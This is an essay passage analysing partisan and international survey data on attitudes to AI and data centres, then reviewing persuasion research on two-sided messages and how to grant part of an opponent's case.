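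Since 2021, one party has overtaken the other in concern about AI, and the gap between them is now about half its earlier size. The last two surveys alone show only a partisan divide opening. If greater concern followed simply from conservative or liberal values, the parties' order should not have reversed in three years.

The obvious explanation is that the presidency changed hands in January 2025 and the new administration took up AI as a cause. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them (The Washington Times, 2026). Yet 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, not far below the 44% of Republicans who said so. Many Democrats seem to think worse of AI companies than they did but better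 of AI itself.

Trust in regulators has moved in the same way. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Bishop, 2025) found that the parties were equally worried about AI but differed widely in how far they trusted the United States to regulate it. By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal reported in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026). People generally trust a government less when the other party runs it, so the reversal probably has little to do with AI.

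### How much party explains

The gap between two parties is easier to judge if we convert it into the share of the differences between people that party accounts for. If the parties are the same size, *g* is the gap between them and *p* is the average of their two percentages, then

share explained = (*g*/2)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The result is zero if the parties answer identically, and 100% if every Democrat says yes and every Republican says no. The table shows the results for the Pew and Ipsos surveys and for a September 2026 poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov polls volunteers, so its row is a little less reliable.

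| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 56% | 49% | 0.5% |
| AI is bad for society (Ipsos) | 63% | 47% | 3% |
| High risk of human extinction (Ipsos) | 40% | 24% | 3% |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 6% |
| Oppose a data centre in own community (Ipsos) | 81% | 58% | 6% |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (Ipsos) | 80% | 54% | 8% |
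| High risk of more economic inequality (Ipsos) | 66% | 36% | 9% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (Ipsos) | 8% at most | about 68% | about 38% |

The Republican figure in the last row is an estimate that combines 80% approval among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, who are about six in ten Republicans, with 49% approval among the rest.

Party explains a great deal of the difference in people's answers when a question names the president, but rather little otherwise. On Pew's question, party explained just over 2% of the differences in 2021, and it explains less now. The inequality question has the second-largest party gap, and Americans disagreed about inequality along party lines long before chatbots existed.

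The parties can also differ on AI while most of their members agree. Most Republicans and most Democrats oppose a data centre in their own community, and most of both want more regulation. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 41% of Americans expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, while 27% expected it to go too far. Worry about too little regulation was the more common in all 50 states. More than a third of people were unsure, which also suggests that the country hasn't split into two sides.

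None of these surveys measures affective polarisation. Respondents gave their views on AI, not on neighbours who love or hate it, so the surveys can't show whether the two teachers who quarrel over chatbots are typical.

### Agreement about jobs, disagreement about remedies

A study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* gives more reason to worry about division. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and work. They used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who tend to give the same set of answers, and found four groups, as Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

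People in the most supportive group thought AI would help workers do their jobs and bring consumers better, cheaper products. They favoured policies that help people adapt, such as retraining. People in the group that felt most threatened thought companies would use AI to replace workers and that consumers would suffer too. They preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, such as restrictions on automation. These beliefs aligned with people's existing politics, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the differences.

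The four groups are weaker evidence of division than they seem, because latent class analysis often sorts people into separate groups when they differ only by degree. The link between people's beliefs and the policies they support is more informative, because it shows what they might end up fighting over.

Republicans and Democrats are unlikely to fight over whether AI will eliminate jobs. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. Only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats told Ipsos there was a big chance that AI would create many new jobs. A partisan argument is more likely over what to do for people who lose their work. Borwein and colleagues may well be right that politicians could start one, but the parties have recently switched places, so it isn't safe to assume which side each would take.

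### Data centres and the 2026 midterms

Data centres are buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and people living near a proposed site often object to the noise, the land and water use, and the effect on their power bills. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity companies in Georgia, after a campaign dominated by rising bills. The following month, the journalist Eric Levitz argued in Vox that the political backlash against AI was overstated.

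By October 2026, ABC News was describing data centres as a key issue in the midterm elections. Among Americans, 66% opposed building new ones in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community. Local opposition was highest in the countryside, at 78%. City dwellers are much less likely to get a data centre, but 69% of them also objected to having one nearby.

President Trump strongly supported data centres, saying they would enrich communities and help America beat China in AI. He had also called warnings about AI a "hoax". Many of his voters disagreed. Among MAGA Republicans, 53% supported building more data centres nationally, which was the highest support in any group but only a slim majority. Non-MAGA Republicans were evenly divided over how he was handling AI.

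Levitz's argument looks poor if a backlash means public hostility, since a two-thirds majority opposes something the president is promoting. There is much less evidence of a backlash that decides elections. 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while Democrats led Republicans by 26% to 19%, after the two had been roughly level in April. A seven-point lead is useful, but voters who are angry about AI and trust neither party to handle it have no obvious way to vote on the issue.

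The election results alone can't show whether data centres reduced the vote for the president's party, because Democrats already had other advantages. ABC's polling also put them ahead in the race for the House of Representatives, with Trump's approval at a record low. A better test would compare districts with similar politics and power bills, some with a proposed data centre and some without. If the president's party lost more support where developers wanted to build, data centres probably contributed to the loss.

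The gap between politicians and the public also exists on issues other than AI. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that ordinary people's opinions are much less closely connected to one another than those of political elites. A senator's positions on chips, copyright and data centres may all follow from one view of the market, while her voters are more likely to want cheaper electricity and a better chatbot.

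### Whether individuals belong to camps

Even if the public as a whole leans one way, each person could still belong firmly to a camp. If so, people who see a lot of good in AI should see very little bad in it, and vice versa. Psychologists have tested this with questionnaires such as the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published in 2020. It scores each person's positive and negative attitudes separately. Many people are impressed by what AI does and also find it sinister, so a high positive score does not guarantee a low negative one.

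*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reviews this research along with a study that divided people into enthusiasts, sceptics and the indecisive. Many people were neither clear enthusiasts nor clear sceptics, which is consistent with Pew's finding that 37% of Americans say they are equally concerned and excited.

This is consistent with the moralisation research, in which a single score best described how people felt about several uses of AI. A single scale doesn't imply two camps. Height is a single scale, for example, and most people are near the middle of it.

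Flanders and Nungsari then ran a stricter test. Earlier studies had grouped people partly by their opinions of AI, so the groups could be expected to differ in those opinions. To see whether the camps would still appear when AI opinions were left out of the grouping, Flanders and Nungsari used World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. A computer sorted these people into 11 profiles using their answers about religion, family, politics, trust and other subjects. The researchers then checked whether the people in each profile thought AI was good or bad for humanity.

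Among those who gave an opinion, 57% thought AI was good. The share ranged from 49% in a profile the researchers call "religious social traditionalists" to 62% among "secular private-choice individualists". But it was 61% in a religious profile that trusts institutions and 54% in a highly secular, cosmopolitan one, so opinion doesn't divide neatly between believers and modernisers. A person's profile accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinions about AI, and the researchers write that "no profile is an AI camp".

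The result could depend on how the computer grouped people. When the researchers repeated the grouping with equal numbers of people from each country, many people changed profile, but the new profiles still accounted for only about 1% of the variation. The finding that values don't sort people into AI camps is therefore more reliable than any of the 11 labels.

Individual values do matter. The best predictor of a favourable opinion of AI was the belief that science and technology make the world better. Given one person who thinks AI is good for humanity and one who thinks it is bad, a model using their other answers can tell which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So opinions about AI follow from other things people believe, but not from the familiar bundles of beliefs that make someone a traditionalist or a liberal.

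This study is limited evidence about the United States in 2026. America is only one of the 24 countries, and the interviews began in 2024 or 2025, when the American parties were still switching positions on AI. The survey also offered no middle answer, and the main analysis leaves out the 4,730 people who had never heard of AI.

### Other countries

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys of 37 countries within a week of each other that seemed to find very different attitudes to AI. Pew's headline was pessimistic, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), while Gallup's was cheerful, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026).

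A person can expect AI to take jobs and still feel positive about it, so the Pew and Gallup results are compatible. In 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

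In the median country in Pew's survey, 41% were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% were mainly concerned. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) explains that Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft is a sponsor with an interest in the answers, but that isn't a reason to throw out the results.

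People in Gallup's survey were more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on their countries. Among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. Americans show the same pattern. In an Ipsos poll, 50% said AI is good for them personally and 42% said it is good for society.

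The United States is one of the gloomier countries in Pew's survey. 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs, the third-highest share after South Korea and Australia (both 76%). The median across countries was 46%, with another 25% unsure. People in poorer countries were generally less worried, and in Nigeria slightly more people expected more jobs (27%) than fewer (26%).

When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, compared with about half of Americans. A year later, South Koreans tied for first in expecting AI to destroy jobs. Their mood may have changed in between, or they may expect job losses without minding them much, perhaps because the country has few young people and they expect a shortage of workers anyway.

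British pollsters have started asking whether AI will divide the country's voters. In October, Freedman (2026) published a guest post by the polling firm Focaldata titled *AI as the next political divide*. AI also seems to be an emerging political divide in the United States, though not yet an established one.

### Common misreadings

People who spend a lot of time online tend to overestimate how divided everyone else is, because those with strong opinions post more. Suppose the 19% of Americans at the extremes of the Ipsos survey post about AI ten times as often as the 80% with milder opinions. For every 80 posts from the milder group, there will be 170 from people who think AI is extremely bad and 20 from people who think it is extremely good. About 70% of the posts will come from the extremes, and a reader might conclude that hardly anyone is in between. The tenfold figure is invented,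 but any ratio above about four would mean that most posts came from the extremes.

View counts are no better as a measure of opinion. The 115 million views of Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic include those of people who agreed with him, people who thought he was a fraud, and people who scrolled past.

Companies often make the opposite mistake of treating the number of people who use AI as proof that the public approves of it. Most American adults under 30 say they use chatbots, but this age group is also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society. They are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as that they help it. People often use things they disapprove of, especially if their classmates or colleagues use them. The Ipsos survey shows that this isn't limited to young people. It found that 50% of Americans think AI is good for them and 57% think it is bad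 for society, so at least 7% must think both.

Campaigners make a similar mistake when they count everyone who is concerned about AI as an opponent of it. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still use it every day and want better rules for it. People who oppose a data centre don't necessarily oppose AI either. In the Ipsos survey, 42% of Americans thought AI was good for society and 72% didn't want a data centre in their community. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% held both views.

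## Granting part of the other side's case, and checking whether it helps

People who think AI is good for society but don't want a data centre nearby already accept part of what each camp says. A speaker can do the same by granting a specific benefit or risk that the other side stresses while keeping their own conclusion. This partial acknowledgement could persuade people, make them more willing to listen, or make the two sides dislike each other less. A message can have one of these effects without the others, so it matters which ones a study measured.

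### How to grant something

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to allow a data centre. The owner would pay $4 million a year in tax, a tenth of the town's budget. In August the building would use as much water as 9,000 homes. Someone writing to the council, for or against, can acknowledge the other side's case in four steps:

1. Name the particular benefit or risk.
2. Say how much it matters.
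3. State your own conclusion, and explain why what you have granted doesn't change it.
4. Say what would change it.

The table shows what a critic and an enthusiast might write without these steps, with a token concession, and with a real one.

| | Critic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | "Please reject the data centre. In August it would use as much water as 9,000 homes, and our reservoir ran low in two of the last five summers." | "Please approve the data centre. It would pay $4 million a year in tax, and we are about to close the library for lack of money." |
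| Token concession | "The data centre may have some benefits, but please reject it. In August it would use as much water as 9,000 homes." | "No project is perfect, and we understand that people have concerns, but please approve the data centre. It would pay $4 million a year in tax." |
| Real concession | "The data centre would pay $4 million a year in tax, a tenth of our budget, and that would keep the library open. Please reject it anyway. It would use as much water as 9,000 homes in August, and a town can find money for a library more easily than it can find another reservoir. If the owner cooled the building with treated waste water, I would support it." | "In August the data centre would use as much water as 9,000 homes, and in a dry year that could mean rationing. Please approve it anyway. We need the $4 million a year, and the new pipeline will bring in four times that much water before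 the building opens. If the pipeline is late, the data centre should open late too." |

The token concessions would fit almost any project, and would still make sense if you replaced "data centre" with "airport". Each real concession contains a fact that the writer would probably have preferred to leave out.

The real concessions also change what the two sides argue about. In the one-sided messages, the critic talks about water and the enthusiast about money, so they haven't contradicted each other. In the last row, both accept the tax and water figures but disagree about whether the town will have enough water. The council can look into that by asking when the pipeline will be finished.

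Some writers are probably mistaken to leave their conclusion unstated for fear that readers will resent being told what to think. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe discusses 17 studies that compared messages with and without an explicit conclusion. The explicit ones were more persuasive (a correlation of about 0.10), and there was no sign that this depended on whether the audience already agreed. In another 18 studies, specific recommendations had a similar advantage over general ones.

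### Answering an argument or only mentioning it

A two-sided message presents its own arguments and the opposing ones, which it may or may not answer. In a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), O'Keefe compared both kinds with one-sided messages. Two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while those that only mentioned them were less persuasive (−0.05 across 65 studies).

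Both effects are small. If readers overall split evenly for and against the writer's view, a correlation of 0.08 corresponds to 54% agreeing after a message that answers the other side and 46% after a one-sided message. For a message that mentions the other side's case without answering it, the equivalent figure is 47.5%, compared with 52.5% for a one-sided message.

*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had already found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages. Mike Allen's meta-analysis the following year had similar results.

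These studies support partial acknowledgement only indirectly. A writer can answer an argument by showing that it is false, or by granting that it is true and explaining why something else matters more. The critic in the table does the second, and the meta-analysis doesn't measure that kind of answer separately. It also doesn't settle how a token concession compares with the other approaches. Conceding "some benefits" gives readers no argument to hold against the writer, so it may do less damage than leaving a specific point unanswered, but it seems unlikely to help much.

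The effects also depend on whether the message is an advertisement. Outside advertising, O'Keefe found that messages that answered the other side were more credible and more persuasive. Advertisements that mentioned a drawback without answering it gained credibility but sold the product no better. A company that admits its chatbot makes mistakes may therefore seem more honest without winning more customers. The audience's education and initial opinion made little difference in O'Keefe's data, contrary to the common advice to use two-sided messages only with educated or hostile audiences.

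A writer can't count on any of this in a particular case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, averaged all 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages and got a correlation of −0.002, presumably because the effects of the two kinds of two-sided message cancelled out. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273, so the next two-sided message might do a good deal better or worse than a one-sided one.

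O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. Even when they narrowed the analysis to a particular type of message or audience, 90 of the 93 intervals they calculated included both positive and negative values, meaning the choice could make a message more or less persuasive. Answering the other side is therefore slightly more likely to help than to hurt.

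Granting part of the other side's case can also fail. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 Germans who believed in homeopathy. In the third, some participants read only that the evidence as a whole shows homeopathy works no better than a placebo. Others read two-sided versions, which also described individual studies in its favour. The first group gave up their belief most often, and most of the two-sided versions did significantly worse.

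In the one exception, people saw the favourable studies first and rated how far they trusted research on homeopathy before learning about the overall evidence. They may have found the research awkward to dismiss after just saying that they trusted it. The sequence is clever, but it seems closer to a trap than to a concession. The experiments show that honesty about contrary evidence sometimes makes a message less persuasive, and a writer may have to accept that.

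### Listeners with moral objections

*When people hold morally-based attitudes* (Young, 2021) describes a study by the psychologists Mengran Xu and Richard Petty that gives some reason to try acknowledging part of the other side's case, even with someone who thinks AI art is simply wrong. Xu and Petty asked 375 Americans for their opinions on gun control or on letting Nazis speak in high schools, and how far those opinions rested on morality. Participants then read an argument for the opposite view. Half the messages also acknowledged a reason for the participant's own view, for example that a Nazi speaker might be "too much" for students of that age.

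People whose opinions were based more on morality were less open to reconsidering them after a one-sided message, but not after a message that acknowledged their side. In a follow-up study, a weak acknowledgement, such as that guns make upsetting loud noises, worked no better than none. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022), a later paper with 963 participants, extended the finding to strong opinions on topics less tied to morality.

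The main effect was on how open people said they were, and people can say they are more open without changing their minds. Still, the result suggests which reason to grant. An enthusiast writing to an illustrator should acknowledge that companies trained image generators on artists' work without asking, not just that some of the pictures are ugly. A critic writing to someone who sees technological progress as a moral duty should acknowledge that people could die if a medical system is delayed.

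Another approach is moral reframing, or arguing for a position in terms of the listener's moral values instead of one's own. A critic of data centres might talk to conservatives about protecting the countryside their grandparents farmed. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, a moral appeal persuaded people better than a practical one if they already saw the issue as a moral one, and worse if they didn't. Most uses of AI in the moralisation surveys drew moral opposition from only a minority, so a moral appeal to the general public could easily be less persuasive than a practical one.

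It may also make a later compromise harder. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with over 4,700 Americans, using messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and practical messages both persuaded people, but the moral ones made them see the issue in more moral terms and the practical ones in less moral terms. *Moral Gridlock?*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes the researchers' warning that attempts to bridge moral divides this way "may backfire".

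For the council, then, "this would use as much water as 9,000 homes" is probably a better argument than "this would betray our children". It may persuade as many people, and it leaves them freer to accept a data centre cooled with waste water.

### Sounding willing to listen

In a disagreement, a person's wording can matter as well as what they grant. In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues studied language that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. They trained an algorithm to recognise this language, then tested what its use predicts. Government executives who sounded more receptive in arguments about policy were more popular as teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

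Those results are correlations, and a receptive editor may simply be a nicer person. But the researchers also gave some writers a "receptiveness recipe", which typically includes restating the other person's point, hedging one's own claims, mentioning areas of agreement and avoiding flat negatives. Readers found messages from writers who followed it more persuasive and were keener to work with those writers in future.

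People are poor judges of their own receptiveness. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness, unlike their partners' ratings, did not predict how others valued them. According to slides on follow-up research from Harvard Kennedy School, people who are told to sound more receptive tend to become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. The enthusiast's token concession in the table has this fault, since it is polite but doesn't show that the writer heard the concern about water.

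### Arguing with a chatbot

A newer experiment, *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), measured polarisation directly in 527 Americans, all Democrats or Republicans. Each received one of four political topics, such as postal voting or oil drilling. Most (469) argued with a chatbot, typically for about 16 minutes, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone. Some had to argue for their own opinion and others against it, and the chatbot always took the opposite side.

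Among people who argued for their own opinion, the chatbot reduced affective polarisation more than the essay did (*d* = 0.33) and moved them further towards the other side's position (*d* = 0.43). Here, *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. These values mean that a random person from the chatbot group would have changed more than a random essay writer about 59% of the time on polarisation and about 62% of the time on position.

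The first result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058), while the second was significant (*p* = 0.017). Neither result held for people who had to argue against their own opinion. They did no better with a chatbot than with an essay. Across all participants, the chatbot showed no advantage in reducing affective polarisation. This may be because people who argued against their own opinion faced a chatbot that defended it eloquently.

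People who softened on postal voting did not soften on three other issues they hadn't discussed. Two weeks later, participants' dislike of people on the other side had returned to roughly where it started. But the second session measured dislike of opponents on a new topic, so it couldn't show whether participants still felt warmer towards their original opponents. One possible harm was that arguing for one's own opinion with the chatbot lowered support for democratic norms compared with the essay (*d* = 0.35), although many people had started at the top of that scale and could only go down.

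The experiment offers little evidence that concessions themselves help. Some chatbots tried to win the argument, and others looked for common ground. The chatbot's approach made no significant difference among people arguing for their own opinion. They seem to have softened because they heard the other side's case, which a chatbot could present without conceding anything. Looking for common ground worked better only with people arguing against their own opinion (*d* = 0.26).

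### A public event on AI risk

At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

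In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

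Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. Before the event, people's estimates had not depended on how much they knew about the subject, but afterwards those who knew more gave lower estimates.

People also became more confident, including some whose estimates hadn't changed. Kestin and Soares read the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that the arguments were changing people's minds. The same link would appear if the speaker's skill had persuaded them instead. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. We should be about as wary of this survey as we would be of one that a chatbot company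 ran at its own product launch.

The event also didn't test whether granting part of the other side's case helps, because the interviewer raised the counterarguments. A fair test would compare the event with the same talk given without the counterarguments.

### The statement of common ground

Two widely read works from April 2025 made very different predictions about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

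In July that year, Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a list of points that both sides might accept, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published that November, lists the resulting 11 points of agreement.

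Several of the points are concessions by one side. The *AI 2027* team granted that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also granted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their forecasts in April. Kapoor and Narayanan granted that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all and their framework would have failed. They also accepted that AI would soon match experts on most existing tests, and that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

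Both sides kept their conclusions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors still think it more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least another 50. Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, but Kokotajlo's side thinks other ways of controlling AI will fail once it becomes superhuman, while Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful about them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a separate reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. A post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a "middle ground" is hard to find.

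The statement also includes the fourth step. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and said this would be more likely if AI became able to improve itself repeatedly (recursive self-improvement). The two groups said they were working on measurements that would show which of the futures they described was arriving. Such work is more useful than a promise to keep an open mind. It resembles the search for cruxes in the forecasters' collaboration, which had moved both sides' estimates only slightly.

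Opponents signed the statement, but their agreement didn't make its predictions reliable. It predicted that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the statement, as *Live Science* reported in September 2026, so that prediction already looks wrong, at least to anyone who counts mathematics as a science.

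The agreements on policy may prove more valuable. Both sides want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. One reader commented that the statement weakened the case of people who treat disagreement among experts as a reason to abandon caution. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) similarly aims to turn polarised arguments about strategy into concrete plans. But nobody seems to have measured whether the joint statement changed its readers' opinions, or their opinions of each other.

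### When a concession does harm

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. A journalist creates it by giving a homeopath and a medical researcher five minutes each. Granting part of the other side's case can also create it if the writer names a benefit without saying how much it matters, since readers may assume that any benefit mentioned is important. If a critic says that an AI tutor helped some pupils, and the figure was 3 out of 200, the critic should include it. If the figure was 150 out of 200, leaving it out would mislead readers in the critic's favour.

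Concessions can also be a tactic. If research shows that admitting a fault makes a company look honest, press offices and campaigners will learn to admit small ones. Anybody can write "we understand that people have concerns", so it is little evidence that the writer means it. Readers can ask whether the writer would repeat the concession to supporters, and whether it commits the writer to anything. For example, the enthusiast in the table has promised to support a delay if the pipeline is late, and the town can hold him to that.

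A writer can fairly make a concession to persuade people, provided that it is true and the writer believes it. The concession is a problem if the writer would drop it as soon as it stopped persuading them.

Unequal power is a harder problem. Suppose an illustrator who is suing an AI company says publicly that its image generator is useful to people who can't draw. The company can quote her in court and in its advertisements. When the company says that artists have suffered, its lawyers can make sure the statement admits no liability. Asking both for equal concessions therefore favours the company. She has good reason to wait until it has granted something that matters, such as a list of the pictures it used to train the generator. The more powerful side usually also has more information, so it can make more useful concessions.

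Even so, the imbalance doesn't make a false claim true. If the illustrator says the generator is useless to everyone, readers who use it will stop believing her about the pictures. She can choose not to mention its uses without denying them.

Sometimes one side is right, as Yandell Henderson was about leaded petrol. But he could have granted that lead made engines run better and still asked for a ban. Partial acknowledgement requires a writer to get the other side's facts right, not to move towards its conclusion. If the other side has no true point that bears on the question, inventing one to grant would be dishonest.

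### How to test a message

Anyone with a mailing list or a modest budget can test whether a concession works. The residents' group that opposes the data centre could randomly assign people to read the critic's one-sided message, the one with a token concession, or the one with a real concession. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read a long, careful letter differ from those who don't. At Harvard, the organisers could have randomly invited half of those who registered to the first evening and the rest to a second, and surveyed everyone between the two.

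The group should write down beforehand what it will measure and which outcome matters most. If a message has no effect and the group tests four unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the group still has a 19% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. For the residents, the main outcome might be opposition to the data centre. They could also ask how fair the writer seems and how readers feel about people on the other side, and check whether readers remember the tax and water figures.

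Some researchers measure persuasion as if moderation were the goal. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of conversations with AI, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted movement from their starting side towards 50 as persuasion. Someone who went from 80 to 60 would score 20, and someone who went from 60 to 80 would score −20. That suits a study of polarisation, but it would be the wrong measure for a message about leaded petrol, where the people at one end of the scale were correct.

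The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*².

Detecting the reduction in affective polarisation in the chatbot experiment, *d* = 0.33, takes about 144 people per group. Zhu and colleagues had 58 essay writers in total, which is one reason to treat their comparison with caution. Two-sided messages have smaller effects. O'Keefe's correlation of 0.08 for answering the other side is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.16, which takes roughly 610 people per group to detect. Detecting the harm from leaving the other side unanswered, a *d* of about 0.1, takes 1,570 per group. A campaign that tries two leaflets on 50 people each will learn almost nothing about which is better.

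A follow-up a few weeks later shows whether any effect lasts, but some people won't come back for it. Zhu and colleagues lost 34% of their participants between sessions. A test with the same losses would have to start with about 218 people per group to end with 144. The organisers should also check whether one message drove away more people than the other, because the groups would then no longer be comparable.

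A result from one pair of letters applies only to those letters. If the letter with the critic's real concession does better, the reason may be that its line about the reservoir is memorable. Testing several versions, as Allen and colleagues did with their 17 messages, gives a better idea of whether the concession itself is responsible. An enthusiast's messages need a separate test, since readers may respond differently to the same candour from someone who wants the project built.

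People who write to a council can use a simpler check than an experiment, taken from the study of AI conversations. Before the conversation, participants read a summary of their own opinion, said whether it captured their view well enough, and could correct it if it didn't. The critic can show her paragraph about the tax and the library to a neighbour who supports the data centre, and ask whether it captures the neighbour's view well enough.
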